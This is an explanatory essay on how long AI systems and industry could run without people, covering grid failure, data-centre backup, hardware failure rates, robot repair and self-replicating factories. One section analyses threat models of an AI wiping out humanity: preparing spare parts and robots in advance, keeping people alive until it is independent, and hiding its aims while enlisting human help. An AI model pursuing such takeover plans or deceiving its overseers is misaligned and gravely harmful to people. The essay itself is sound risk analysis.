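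The United Nations University forecasts that supplying data centres with electricity will take more than 14,500 km² of land by 2030 (UNRIC, *UN Scientists*, 2026). The underlying report, *Environmental Cost of AI's Energy Use* (Aczel, Chamanara and colleagues, 2026), also warns that low-carbon electricity does not always use less land or water.

*Global Renewables Watch* (Robinson, Ortiz and colleagues, 2025) identified 86,410 large solar sites from satellite images taken up to mid-2024. Solar power supplied 8.7% of the world's electricity in 2025. Solar farms commonly produce an average of 5 to 10 watts per square metre of land, so if none of the world's solar power came from rooftops, the farms would cover about 30,000 to 60,000 km².

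Mines, data centres and solar farms together occupy roughly 160,000 km². Farming takes up about 48 million km², a third of it cropland, so these sites cover an area equal to about 1% of the world's cropland. To displace a tenth of the cropland, their total area would have to grow about elevenfold, with all the new sites on cropland. If their area doubled every five years, this would take about 17 years.

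Losing a tenth of the cropland would not starve everyone, because about a third of the world's grain now feeds animals. Much of the new industry could also go off cropland, since solar farms work well in deserts and mines have to be where the ore is. The danger is greatest where flat, well-watered land near a city or power line suits both farms and factories.

Estimates of data centres' water use vary widely. Rystad Energy counted 222 billion litres of cooling water for 2025, according to Down To Earth's *Data centre water consumption could triple to 644 billion litres by 2030*. The engineering firm Arup cites an International Energy Agency estimate of 560 billion litres a year, and the United Nations University puts the 2025 total at 4.5 trillion litres. Masanet shows that differences in method alone can change an estimate for the United States 24-fold. One major choice is whether to include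 the water used to generate the data centres' electricity, which can make up 80% or more of the total, according to a World Bank blog post.

Even the highest of these estimates is small compared with the water used for farming. People withdraw about 3,900 trillion litres of fresh water a year from rivers, lakes and aquifers, according to Voronoi, a site that publishes data graphics. Agriculture accounts for 72% of that, according to *Agricultural water management*, a page from the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization. Data centres' 4.5 trillion litres is about 0.1% of the total. Their true share is somewhat higher, because the total includes water that farms and towns return to its source, while the data-centre figure counts only water that isn't returned.

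Marino estimates that a person needs to drink at least 1 litre or so of water a day at rest in mild conditions, and 4 litres or more when walking in the heat. For eight billion people, that comes to between 3 and 12 trillion litres a year, which is about as much as data centres already use. Irrigation uses far more than either, so in a worldwide water shortage people would run short of food long before they ran short of drinking water.

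Serious shortages can arise much sooner in some places. Google's data centre in Council Bluffs, Iowa, used about 4.9 billion litres of drinking-quality water in 2024, according to *Position* (2026), a paper on the environmental footprint of open-source AI. That is roughly as much as 12,000 households use. The paper also cites an analysis of 14,000 data-centre sites that found a quarter may face greater water scarcity by 2050. About 1.2 billion people live in farming areas with severe water constraints. The supply of renewable water per person fell by 7% in a decade, according to FAO's *AQUASTAT water data snapshot 2025* (2025).

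An industry with plenty of energy could make more fresh water by removing the salt from seawater. This takes about 3.5 kilowatt-hours per thousand litres, so replacing all the water that farms withdraw would take about 10,000 terawatt-hours a year, roughly a third of the electricity the world now generates. Pumping the water inland would take more. A much larger machine economy could easily supply the power if whoever controlled it chose to.

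### Toxic pollution and radiation

The whole atmosphere is hard to poison directly. It weighs about 5 × 10¹⁸ kg, so raising the level of a gas by one part per million by weight takes 5 billion tonnes of that gas, more than twice the world's annual output of steel. Industry releases carbon dioxide on that scale, but even carbon dioxide would not reach poisonous levels. Burning all 5,000 billion tonnes of fossil carbon would add at most about 2,400 parts per million, and workplace rules commonly allow 5,000 over an eight-hour day. Keeling and colleagues point to separate research on whether smaller increases impair thinking.

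Industrial poisons are more dangerous when they stay close to people or when small amounts destroy something that people depend on. Smoke and exhaust already contribute to millions of early deaths a year, mostly near their sources. CFCs are almost harmless to breathe, but a few parts per billion of chlorine in the upper atmosphere thinned the ozone layer, which protects people and crops from ultraviolet light. Among pollutants that could threaten everyone, the most worrying are therefore long-lasting chemicals with indirect effects that scientists may not notice for decades.

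Machines have a clearer advantage over people when the hazard is radiation. A sudden dose of 4 to 5 grays kills about half of the people exposed if they go untreated. Ordinary computer chips often survive ten or more times that dose, and chips built for spacecraft survive far more. But ordinary industrial growth does not spread lethal radiation across continents. That would take a nuclear war or an extraordinary series of accidents.

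The 1986 accident at Chernobyl, in Ukraine, shows that industry can carry on in a place where people can no longer live. The authorities evacuated the surrounding towns, but staff kept at least one of the plant's other reactors running until December 2000. These workers travelled in from outside, which would be impossible if the whole planet were contaminated.

### What harms machines more than people?

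Some changes would damage machines but leave people almost unharmed. In March 1989 a geomagnetic storm, a disturbance of the Earth's magnetic field caused by eruptions from the Sun, brought down Quebec's power grid in about 90 seconds. Six million people lost electricity for hours, but the storm did not physically harm them. A stronger storm could damage large transformers, which can take a year or more to replace. Cotra lists such storms among the dangers that AI systems would have to anticipate if they were on their own, and adds that the systems might also have to adapt to heat and pollution from their own factories.

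Electronics are also more sensitive than people to some kinds of pollution. Hydrogen sulphide, a gas from volcanoes, sewage and oil refining, corrodes the copper and silver in circuit boards. Guidelines for data centres recommend keeping it to a few parts per billion, although workers can safely breathe hundreds of times as much. People can live in salt air, but it rusts steel and damages electrical contacts.

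Chip factories need water with no more than a few parts per trillion of some impurities, whereas good drinking water can contain hundreds of parts per million of dissolved minerals. A factory purifies its own water, so it can start with an ordinary supply, but it stops if the supply or the purification plant fails.

Dust can also disable machines, even on Mars, which Critch and Krueger count among the places that suit machines better than people. A dust storm there ended the Opportunity rover's mission in 2018 by blocking the sunlight it ran on. The InSight lander's mission ended in 2022 because dust had built up on its solar panels, which someone could have wiped clean on Earth.

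Fairly few kinds of disaster would therefore kill people but spare machines. They include pandemics, crop diseases and the loss of pollinating insects, though after a pandemic many machines would soon need attention from people who had died.

Extreme humid heat could kill people who had no air conditioning while dry-cooled data centres kept running. But heat strains power grids, and in 2003 and 2022 it forced French nuclear plants to cut output because the rivers that cool them were too warm.

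Nuclear winter would harm machines too, even though cold air makes computers easier to cool. Smoke from burning cities would block sunlight, ruining harvests for years and cutting the output of solar farms. The war would also destroy ports, factories and power stations, and the electromagnetic pulse from a high-altitude nuclear explosion could disable grids far from any target. A volcanic winter, like the one that followed the eruption of Tambora in 1815, could cause crop failures with much less damage to industry.

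### Have societies stopped such damage before?

The Montreal Protocol is the best evidence that governments can curb dangerous industrial pollution. Countries agreed to it in 1987, two years after scientists reported a hole in the ozone layer over Antarctica. Rich countries ended nearly all production of CFCs by 1996 and developing countries by 2010, and the world has now phased out about 99% of the chemicals the treaty first covered. Enforcement has worked too. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC had been rising since about 2012. They traced much of the increase to eastern China, and by 2019 emissions had fallen again.

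Greenhouse gases are the best evidence that societies can fail to curb pollution. Governments agreed in 1992 to prevent dangerous climate change, but carbon dioxide emissions from energy have since grown by more than half. They rose by 1.1% in 2025, when fossil fuels still provided 86% of the world's energy, according to the Energy Institute. Solar generation grew by 30% that year, and renewables provided more of the growth in energy supply than any other source, but the supply of coal, oil and gas also grew.

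CFCs were easier to ban than fossil fuels would be, because a few chemical companies made most of them and could sell substitutes. Fossil fuels run most of the economy, and many countries depend on selling them. Limiting data centres' use of land and water falls somewhere in between in difficulty. Dry coolers and desert sites are alternatives, but they often cost more, and there are thousands of owners and local authorities to persuade.

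The ozone layer also shows how long recovery can take even when a treaty works. Scientists expect the layer over Antarctica to return to its 1980 condition in about 2066, nearly 80 years after the treaty was signed. An industry that doubled every five years would have grown sevenfold in the 14 years between the discovery of the danger and the treaty.

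## What would happen to today's machines if people were gone?

Machines that can withstand more heat or radiation than people still depend on people to run and repair them. If everyone died tomorrow and nothing else changed, most of North America would probably lose electricity within about a day, and nearly every other industry there would stop too. The table shows what would then happen to an AI data centre. The last two rows apply only if the data centre keeps its power and cooling.

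| What happens | When | How firm the estimate is |
|---|---|---|
| Most of the grid goes dark | Within about 24 hours | An engineer's informal guess, now rather old |
| The diesel for backup generators runs out | About 2 days later at full load | A figure from a company that sells an alternative to diesel |
| Computers overheat if the cooling stops while they are running | Seconds to minutes | A consultancy's computer model, checked against one live test |
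| Half the AI servers have failed | 1 to 3 years | A rough calculation from operators' failure rates |
| The AI chips reach the end of their usual working life | 5 to 7 years | A rule of thumb, which spares and light use would extend |

### The first day

Automatic controls match electricity supply to demand from second to second, but people bring the fuel, answer alarms, decide which power stations to start, and reroute power when a line fails.

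Estimates of how long the power grid would last without people are informal. *When the zombies take over, how long till the electricity fails?*, from the question-and-answer column The Straight Dope, draws on its writer Una's months of experience in power-station control rooms. Una expected coal plants to fail first. Bulldozers push their coal from an outdoor heap onto a conveyor that fills bunkers inside the plant. Full bunkers hold 8 to 24 hours' worth of coal or a little more, but some plants would start losing power after two to four hours. Operators also have to respond to a critical alarm every one to three hours on average. Una expected many coal plants to shut themselves down within 12 to 18 hours.

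According to EIA's *Electricity Monthly Update* (2026), American coal plants held enough coal in September to last about 110 days, but the coal would stay in the heap without people to drive the bulldozers.

Gas turbines need less attention. Una worked at a plant that ran for three days at a time while its staff did little except lower the output at night and raise it in the morning. But the pipelines that supply such plants would probably hold pressure for only one to three days. Two nuclear operators guessed that a modern reactor might run for a few days to a week. Most hydroelectric plants would last days or weeks, because they have few controls and plenty of water behind the dam.

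The grid would fail sooner than many of the plants connected to it, because each plant that shuts down puts more strain on the rest. In the blackout of August 2003, more than 265 North American power plants went offline within a few hours despite people's efforts to save them. Operators isolated part of western New York with nearly 6,000 megawatts of supply and later used that supply to restart the rest. Without people, Una expected scattered blackouts within 4 to 6 hours, an unstable grid within 12, and no power across most of the United States and Canada within 24.

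National Geographic's *Preparing for the Zombie Apocalypse* (2013) also says power plants would shut down within 24 hours. Neither article is a formal study, and Una was writing when coal supplied about half of American electricity, whereas coal now supplies less than a fifth. The change probably wouldn't keep the power on much longer, since gas has replaced much of the coal and most solar and wind farms switch off when the grid they are synchronised with goes down. Countries that rely on hydropower might keep power for longer.

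Real emergencies support this picture. In February 2021, a winter storm in Texas raised demand for electricity while freezing power plants and their fuel supplies, so operators had to disconnect customers (Crump, 2022, *How Long Would Society Last During a Total Grid Collapse?*). The state's grid operator later said the system had come within 4 minutes and 37 seconds of total collapse.

A small, automated grid could outlast all of this. National Geographic suggests that a microgrid, which combines solar panels or wind turbines with batteries and automatic controls, could run by itself for days, weeks or possibly years. Some data centres already have their own power supply, but most of the large new supplies burn gas delivered by pipeline.

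### Backup power and cooling

When the grid fails, batteries keep a data centre's computers running until its diesel generators start, which takes a few minutes at most. Most data centres store enough diesel for about 48 hours, according to Enchanted Rock's *Refueling Diesel*. A 500-megawatt site would burn nearly 140,000 litres an hour. Enchanted Rock sells gas-powered backup, so it has a reason to stress the limits of diesel, but the burn rate is simple to calculate.

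An AI system that detected that nobody was coming might stretch two days of fuel to nearly three weeks by switching off nine-tenths of the computers. The generators would then become the weak point, because they also need oil and filters. National Geographic reports that backup generators at places such as hospitals and military bases have a 40% failure rate and usually last no more than a day or two untended.

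Data centres still need cooling during the switch to backup power, because batteries keep the computers running and producing heat. Those batteries don't always power the pumps and chillers. *Why the seconds after failure matter to data centre cooling* (Wild, 2026) describes computer models of a power cut at a data centre. In the models, temperatures passed the recommended limits within seconds when the cooling equipment had no batteries and there was no store of chilled water. A large enough tank of chilled water kept temperatures within the limits until the chillers restarted. Wild's employer sells this kind of modelling, but its prediction for the water tanks came within 0.2 °C of measurements from a live test.

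The computers would normally slow down or switch off when they overheat, so a cooling failure need not ruin them. During an outage in Sydney, though, the water became so hot that the chillers shut down again minutes after restarting. A technician would ordinarily resolve this. With nobody there, the computers might stay off permanently, even if there was fuel in the tanks and nothing was broken.

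### How fast do the parts fail?

Even if the data centre had a reliable microgrid and working cooling, its computers would still break. Companies that train large AI models have published figures on how often this happens. A training run may connect tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips that do most AI computation.

While training its Llama 3 model on up to 16,384 GPUs, Meta had 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days, or about one every three hours. Software dealt with nearly all of them, and *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that staff had to intervene substantially only three times.

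In *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs*, Salpekar, Varma and colleagues (2026) counted 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers during a later run on about 32,000 GPUs, 78% of them caused by hardware. With 100,000 GPUs, they expect a failure every 18 minutes. Restarting the whole run takes about 10 minutes, which leaves only 8 of every 18 minutes, or 44%, for useful work. They raised this share to 80% by dividing the GPUs into groups that could each drop out and rejoin while the others kept running.

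This automatic recovery keeps the work going but doesn't repair the hardware. The software stops using a faulty server, switches to a spare and resumes from the last saved copy. Technicians then repair the server or send it back to the manufacturer. Without them, the supply of working servers would keep shrinking.

If every hardware fault in Meta's run had permanently disabled a server, about 0.18% of the servers would have been lost each day, and half would have gone in just over a year. This overstates the loss, because many servers work again after a restart. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates from IBM of 2 to 5% a month, with many of the failures needing repair by the supplier. If those are shares of servers lost for good, half would be gone after 13 months to 3 years, and a tenth would still be working after about 4 to 9 years. An AI system that could manage on a tenth of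 its computers might therefore last that long, provided that no shared part, such as a transformer or a main cooling pump, failed first.

Some faults are also hard to find. In the Meta run, 37 interruptions came from servers that made arithmetic errors. Engineers traced them to seven machines, but the investigations took several hours to several days. In one case, the fault had corrupted 32 numbers out of 2 trillion.

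Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a much smaller cluster of 504 GPUs in 63 servers, which had 17 failures in 55 days. When training stopped, software tried to restart it about every 11 minutes. It made 73 attempts across 12 incidents, succeeding in four incidents and failing in the other eight. Its 33% success rate was well above the 12.5% for manual restarts. Staff from five organisations also worked to diagnose a storage problem on the cluster that appeared only when about 60 servers ran together.

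### Equipment designed to run without people

Ordinary data centres are designed to have technicians nearby, but Microsoft designed one to run without them. In 2018 its Project Natick team sank a steel cylinder containing 864 servers to the seabed off Orkney, Scotland, about 36 metres down. The team had filled the cylinder with dry nitrogen and left it sealed for two years.

Microsoft's *Project Natick* reports that servers sealed under the sea failed at one-eighth the rate of a control group on land. The company later gave the counts as six failures among 855 servers under the sea and eight among 135 on land. With so few failures, the true ratio could be quite different, but the sealed servers clearly did well. The team thought it helped that the servers were in nitrogen, which is less corrosive than oxygen, and that nobody was there to bump into things.

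Project Natick still depended on people. They ran the servers remotely, and Orkney's grid supplied the power. Marine crews needed a calm sea and a full day to lower the cylinder, and the same again to raise it. Nobody repaired the broken servers, because the plan for such a data centre was to leave them switched off and replace the whole set about every five years. The design greatly extends the time until something breaks, but it doesn't help the machines repair themselves. The servers were also ordinary ones, whereas AI servers run hotter and seem to fail more often.

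Evidence from other data centres gives some support to the idea that machines are safer without people around. *Annual outage analysis 2026* (Donnellan, Lawrence and Weinschenk, 2026) identifies human error as a contributing factor in nine out of ten outages. In November 2025, staff at a data centre near Chicago failed to drain the cooling towers properly before freezing weather. The building overheated, which halted trading on the CME, one of the world's largest derivatives exchanges, for more than 10 hours. The first attempts to fix the problem made it worse, according to Bloomberg's *CME Data Center Outage Caused by Human Error, CyrusOne Says* (2025). But the owner ended the outage by sending in more engineers. Without people there might be fewer outages, but any that equipment couldn't clear by itself would be permanent.

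Some factories run "lights out", with nobody on the production floor. The best-known belongs to the Japanese company Fanuc, whose robots have been building other robots since 2001, reportedly for up to 30 days at a time without supervision. The factory still depends on people, because Fanuc buys chips, bearings and metal from suppliers with human workers, and its own staff design the robots and maintain the production line.

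Mining companies have automated haulage in a similar way. Rio Tinto runs well over 100 driverless lorries at its iron-ore mines in the Pilbara region of Western Australia, and controllers in Perth, about 1,500 km away, supervise them. The company estimated that each driverless lorry worked about 700 hours more in 2017 than one with a driver. It also runs driverless trains to the coast. People still operate most of the diggers that load the lorries, and mechanics change tyres and rebuild engines. Driving was a good job to automate first because it is repetitive and happens on roads that the company controls, while repairs are different each time.

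### Could robots do the repairs?

Cotra and Lee give different reasons why humanoid robots are not yet much use. Cotra suspects the robots' brains are the main limit, and she points to Google DeepMind videos of robots coping with small changes in their surroundings. Lee thinks their bodies are also far from good enough, particularly their hands, because picking something up without crushing it takes exactly the right force.

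Repairs are also hard because they take many steps. A robot that got each step right 96% of the time would complete a 20-step repair without a mistake only 44% of the time. A robot that noticed its mistakes and tried again would do much better, as long as the mistakes didn't break anything.

Robots also wear out, and people repair them. Just Tech's *Behind the Curtain* describes a year spent with a robotics laboratory, where repairing a humanoid often took several people between a few days and two weeks. Even experienced staff often made mistakes and had to take everything apart again. When a four-legged robot lost contact with its control system, the engineers laughed and said there were thirty possible causes. These were research prototypes, and commercial robots should be sturdier. But in his debate with Cotra, Lee gives repair as one of his main reasons for doubting that humanoids will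 soon replace people, since a robot that had to go back to the factory every week with a worn-out elbow motor would not be worth buying.

Driverless taxis are the most mature robots working among the public. Lee says that Waymo's self-driving technology now basically works, but that the company will need years of expansion before most taxis are driverless. In November 2026, California barred Waymo's cars from freeways after several drove into a stretch closed for construction. Waymo then paused its driverless freeway rides nationwide. Remote staff, some of them in the Philippines, also help when a car meets a situation it can't resolve. In a city without people, the cars would have no pedestrians to avoid, but they would soon encounter fallen trees, floods and broken traffic lights, the kinds of unusual event that still cause trouble.

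Partial automation does not necessarily reduce the number of people at work. Lee expects firms to automate 95 to 99% of many jobs, hire people to do the rest, and then expand the whole system. Data centres also still rely on people when something goes wrong. Bloomberg reported that after the cooling failure near Chicago, the owner's plan for future cold weather included more engineers on site.

### Would killing everyone also doom the AI?

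The AI Impacts post *A TAI which kills all humans might also doom itself* argues from this dependence that a transformative artificial intelligence (TAI) would destroy what keeps it running if it killed everyone. The post responds to a scenario in which a very capable system kills all humans in the same second. Such a system would need electricity from a grid that people run. Its GPUs would need replacing after about five to seven years, and only a few companies can carry out each step of making new ones. Much of those companies' knowledge exists only in the heads of engineers who learned it on the job.

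The AI might work out how to do everything itself. AI Impacts accepts this, but points out that the AI couldn't be sure without trying, and that people would notice it making semiconductors or running its own grid more easily than they would detect a hidden motive. The AI could instead persuade or force the right people to help, but there are many of them, all over the world. If it doesn't care about surviving, the argument fails, but so does much of the reason to expect it to seize power, which also assumes long-term goals.

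The main reply in the comments is that a system able to kill everyone at once would be capable enough to foresee this problem, and would either make itself independent first or wait. Another commenter, on the AI Impacts site, complained that the post omits the AI's perspective. This commenter suggested imagining a person with the kind of influence AI systems might soon have, such as the finance chief of a medium-sized technology company, and asking what that person could do to help an AI keep running without people.

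Someone could prepare the machines in advance by approving solar panels and batteries for a data centre, ordering extra spare parts, or investing in a robot factory. The world also has an enormous number of chips, including new ones in warehouses, and unused chips may last for decades. An AI with a few solar-powered computers and some working robots could scavenge for years before it had to make a chip. The five-to-seven-year figure is therefore a poor guide to how long a well-prepared system would last, although its robots would have to be able to repair one another.

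The reply is right about a careful and very capable system, but the original scenario still fails for the systems that exist now. Only the AI Impacts argument's claim about timing still holds. An AI that wanted to survive would have reason to keep people alive until it could do without them. That might take less than ten years on Cotra's forecast or about 50 on Lee's, a difference that comes mostly from their disagreement about robots. One commenter expected that an AI could become independent with the fewest resources by keeping some people around for generations.

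The argument about detection is weaker than it looks because an AI could learn to run a chip factory openly, as a successful commercial product. AI Impacts assumes that people would be alarmed to find an AI learning to do this, but chip companies would pay a great deal for that ability, and Cotra expects strong commercial pressure to build it.

A less capable system might also destroy its own support by mistake. One commenter compared this to a nuclear meltdown rather than a nuclear war. In this scenario, an AI acting out the part of a villain takes over computers, communications and power supplies without thinking through the consequences. When it later needs maintenance, it tries to call the right people, but nobody answers and the phones no longer work. The machines would not outlast people for long in this case.

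Researchers at RAND, an American research organisation, reached a related conclusion by asking what an AI would need to cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the project, writes in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* that the AI would have to adopt extinction as a goal, control the physical systems that posed the threat, get people to help while hiding what it was doing, and keep operating without people to support it. The attempt would fail if any of these four conditions were not met.

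RAND's team included the last condition because people are numerous, adaptable and spread across the planet, so some would survive the start of any catastrophe. The AI would therefore have to keep acting after society had begun to collapse. AI Impacts argues that an AI without its own industry would be unwise to kill everyone, while RAND concludes that it would be unable to finish doing so. The AI would not need to sustain itself forever, though. A few years of stored parts and solar power might be enough, which would be much easier than making its own chips.

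Vermeer also writes that none of the team's scenarios could happen by accident. That conflicts with Critch and Krueger's view that industry's side effects could kill everyone without anyone intending it. But the team studied deliberate attempts. If industry slowly poisoned the Earth, people would still be working in it for most of that time, so the fourth condition would matter only near the end.

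### What if half or nine-tenths of people died?

Cotra guesses that AI systems now need the work of tens of millions of people. Even if the population fell by 90%, the survivors would far outnumber that workforce. A shortage would come from losing particular skills in particular places. Demand for electricity would fall too, so the survivors could close most power stations and combine their crews, within limits. A reactor needs roughly the same control-room crew whether it supplies a million people or a hundred thousand. In the United States, a reactor operator's licence is also specific to a plant, because no two plants are quite alike.

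The 2020 pandemic tested power companies on a much smaller scale. EDF, which runs France's nuclear plants, said it could operate them for three months with a quarter of the staff absent, or for two to three weeks with 40% absent. New York's grid operator had several dozen control-room staff and support workers live on site for weeks to avoid catching the virus. American regulators let nuclear plants apply for permission to have staff work up to 86 hours a week.

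The power stayed on, but maintenance suffered. EDF had to reschedule repairs and refuelling, and in April 2020 it cut its forecast for that year's nuclear output from at least 375 terawatt-hours to about 300. Actual output was about 335. Most of the missing workers were at home and later came back, so this is weak evidence about the effects of losing half the workers for good. It does suggest that a depleted workforce can keep equipment running for months while postponing the maintenance needed for longer-term operation.

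In the gradual version of Una's answer about zombies, operators have time to prepare. They would cut off whole districts, divide the grid into islands so that one failure could not spread, and disable less important alarms. Hydroelectric plants would run until an essential part wore out. Nuclear plants might run for a year or more, but Una doubted that anyone could refuel them if 90% of the country's nuclear technicians were gone. Coal plants could make today's stocks last about seven months by halving their output, and a few plants built next to mines might run for years. Gas would be the most vulnerable, because wells and pipelines need constant work and most plants store little or no gas.

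Chips are a harder case because they depend on many small groups of specialists. Suppose making an advanced chip requires 100 groups, each with knowledge nobody else has, and one survivor is enough to preserve a group's knowledge. If everyone has the same independent chance of dying, the chance that all the knowledge survives depends heavily on the size of the groups.

| People in each group | Chance of losing a given group if half die | Chance of keeping all 100 if half die | Chance of losing a given group if nine-tenths die | Chance of keeping all 100 if nine-tenths die |
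|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 3% | 4% | 59% | Almost none |
| 10 | 0.1% | 91% | 35% | Almost none |
| 50 | Almost none | Almost 100% | 0.5% | 60% |

The figure of 100 groups is invented, but the pattern holds for other numbers. If half of humanity died, somebody who understood each step would probably survive, unless the groups were tiny. If nine-tenths died, there would probably be at least one step that no survivor understood. Real deaths would also be concentrated in particular places. TSMC, which makes most of the world's advanced chips, employs more than 80,000 people, mostly in Taiwan. Only one company, ASML in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the finest patterns. A disaster that hit either place harder than average could stop production even if most of humanity survived.

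Survivors could relearn lost skills with help from retired engineers, written records and AI systems. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry disappeared and left the machines and textbooks behind, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart the factories. After a 90% loss, a few thousand of TSMC's staff would remain, so recovery should be faster. Older kinds of chip would return first because more companies know how to make them.

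Mining would probably be the survivors' smallest problem. Many mining jobs take months to learn, compared with years for chip making, and 800 million people would inherit the copper and steel of a world built for eight billion. Scrap could replace most new ore for decades. There would be a similar surplus of computers, but GPUs wear out in five to seven years of normal use, so the survivors would have much less time to restart a chip factory.

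## What would a production system without people have to contain?

Stored chips and spare parts would eventually run out, so a machine economy could repair itself indefinitely only if it supplied all its own replacements. A production system's *closure* is the share of its parts, materials, energy and know-how that it can supply itself. A system with 95% closure gets the other 5% from elsewhere.

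A production system needs materials, energy, replacement parts and the ability to find faults, and it can have plenty of one and still fail for lack of another. Suppose a steelworks has its own ore mine and solar farm. It has the materials and energy to make steel for as long as the ore lasts, but it can't make replacement chips for its control computers. Even with spare chips in stock, it would stop when a chip failed if no person or machine could work out which one to replace.

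### A machine that builds its own copy

In the 1940s the mathematician John von Neumann asked how a machine might reproduce. Freitas and Zachary (1981) describe the version of his idea that is closest to engineering. The machine sits in a "sea" of spare parts and follows instructions on a memory tape. It picks up a part, checks whether the tape calls for it, and throws it back if not. It joins the right parts together until it has built a duplicate, copies its own tape onto the duplicate's blank one, and switches the duplicate on.

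Von Neumann proved that self-reproduction is possible in an abstract model made of cells, so logic doesn't rule it out. But his less abstract model, in which a machine builds a copy of itself from a sea of parts, leaves out nearly all of industry, because the parts are already made and never run out.

*Replicating systems concepts* (1982), from a 1980 NASA summer study, proposes an automated factory on the Moon that could build copies of itself. In Freitas and Zachary's version, a rocket delivers a 100-tonne "seed", which robots unpack into a disc 120 metres across. Mining robots dig up lunar soil, a chemical plant separates it into elements, and other machines cast, cut and assemble the parts. The seed was meant to produce 100 tonnes of its own components a year, enough for one more seed.

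The team calculated how much soil the factory would have to process to obtain every chemical element it needed. The amount depended on what the factory was made of.

| Materials the factory is made of | Number of elements | Soil needed per kilogram of factory, for 100% closure |
|---|---|---|
| The team's own lunar design | 18 | 45 kg |
| An average of the main non-fuel materials Americans used in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 kg |
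| A fuller list of the materials US industry used in the 1970s | 84 | 2,984 kg |

In all three cases, 2 to 14 kg of soil was enough for more than 90% closure. The last few per cent required roughly ten to a thousand times as much soil, because the scarcest element determines the total. Lunar soil contains about 14 parts per million of copper, so a kilogram of copper would take about 70 tonnes of soil. Copper ore on Earth is several hundred times richer, so these figures are too pessimistic for a system here. Even so, a design that uses only a few common elements would be much easier to close.

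These figures cover elements only. The team never listed every part in its factory, but it did describe the condition under which such a list would come to an end. Suppose a factory uses *N* kinds of part, and making each kind requires machines that contain, on average, *m* further kinds. Those need further kinds in turn, so the total is

N + Nm + Nm² + … = N ÷ (1 − m), as long as *m* is less than 1.

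A factory that starts with 1,000 kinds of part would need 2,000 in all if *m* is 0.5 and 10,000 if *m* is 0.9. If *m* is 1 or more, the list never ends. The list is clearly finite for the world's industry as a whole, since people already make every machine with the help of other machines. The NASA team did not know how small a self-sufficient machine economy could be.

### Why 95% closure is not enough

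Earlier studies of manufacturing in space had estimated that a factory could reach 90 to 96% closure. The NASA team called the remaining items "vitamin parts". They were mostly light and hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments, and the team thought it might be cheaper to keep sending them from Earth.

That is sensible while deliveries continue. If a factory makes a share *c* of its own mass, each imported tonne lets it build 1 ÷ (1 − *c*) tonnes of machinery. When *c* is 95%, that is 20 tonnes, and at 99% it is 100. Once deliveries end, the factory can build only 20 or 100 tonnes for each tonne in its stores before production stops.

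Closure by mass also overstates how self-sufficient a system is, because the parts it can't make weigh so little. Counting kinds of part gives a better idea of the problem. Suppose a system can make 95% of all kinds, and the missing kinds are distributed randomly among machines. A machine with 100 kinds of part then has only a 0.6% chance (0.95¹⁰⁰) of being one the system can make every part for. Most important machines, including robots, have far more than 100 kinds.

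Suppose a machine economy has a million robots and makes all their parts except one, which it imports and which each robot needs replaced every two years. The robots use 500,000 of these parts a year, so if imports end, a stock of three million lasts six years. After that the robots begin to stop, and within about two more years all of them have stopped.

The robots could make the stock last longer by doing less. If 900,000 of them shut down, the remaining 100,000 would have enough parts for 60 years, provided the parts kept that long in storage. If the fleet instead doubled every year, the stock would run out in about a year and a half, because each new robot would need the part too.

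### From quartz to an AI chip

The silicon in an AI chip comes from ordinary quartz. The purest quartz, much of it from around Spruce Pine in North Carolina, goes into the crucibles in which manufacturers melt the silicon. Crushing and washing the rock is largely automatic, but people still plan the blasting, drive most of the loaders, and restore the site after a disaster, as they did when Hurricane Helene closed the Spruce Pine mines in 2024.

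Electric furnaces heat the quartz with coal and wood chips to produce crude silicon, and chemical plants purify it until fewer than one atom in a billion is an impurity. Computers control most of this, but crews draw off the molten silicon and reline the furnaces. Other machines grow the purified silicon into large single crystals and slice them into wafers. These machines need little supervision while they run, but people reload and clean them between crystals.

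The chip factory is probably the most automated part of the production chain, and also the hardest to run without people. A wafer goes through a thousand or more steps over about three months. Overhead vehicles carry it from machine to machine, and software chooses the route. But engineers diagnose failed batches, adjust machines that have drifted, and take machines apart for maintenance.

The lithography machines that print the finest chip patterns are the extreme case. ASML's machines have more than 100,000 parts and produce light by firing a laser at droplets of molten tin 50,000 times a second. ASML stations engineers near its customers' factories to maintain the machines. A self-repairing machine economy would have to do this maintenance, build new lithography machines, and make the mirrors and lasers that ASML buys from specialists.

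Machines also do most of the work of packaging the chips and mounting them on circuit boards. Building the data centre is much less automated, because electricians and pipefitters have to work on a site that changes every day. The same is true of building the power station and the lines that connect it.

### From copper ore to a robot

A robot needs copper for its motors and wiring. The average copper content of mined ore has fallen from about 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today, according to *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 1*, a 2026 analysis of how fast an automated economy could grow. A tonne of copper therefore takes about 200 tonnes of ore. Driverless lorries haul the rock at some mines, and computers run the mills that grind it, but people still load most of the explosives, clear blockages, replace the mills' worn steel linings and handle the molten metal at the smelter.

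Each joint in a humanoid robot also needs a reducer, a set of precise gears that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A humanoid has 20 to 40 of them. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) identifies reducers as the part most likely to hold back production. If the world's entire current output went to humanoids, it would be enough for about 500,000 a year, some 30 times the number made in 2025. Computer-controlled tools cut the gears to within a few thousandths of a millimetre, and skilled workers set up the tools and deal with bad batches.

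Robots have begun to help with assembly. On 12 September 2026, the Chinese company UBTECH started production at a plant in Liuzhou that can make a humanoid every ten minutes and 10,000 a year, according to Gasgoo's *One Unit Rolls Off Every 10 Minutes* (2026). Its annual capacity is more than half of the roughly 16,000 humanoids that all companies made in 2025. Kanchwala (2026) reports in *China's UBTECH Opens World's First 10,000-Unit Humanoid Robot Factory* that the robots currently assist with manufacturing, testing and storage, although the industry's slogan is "robots making robots".

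Progress can be measured against the NASA team's plan for developing a self-copying factory. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same. It would then learn to make other useful things, then to start from metal bars and sheets, and finally to start from ore. UBTECH's robots have not completed the first step, since people still do part of the assembly. Progress has been slow by this measure. Freitas and Zachary reported in 1981 that Fanuc was about to open an "unmanned" factory, with 100 supervisory staff, where robots would make robots.

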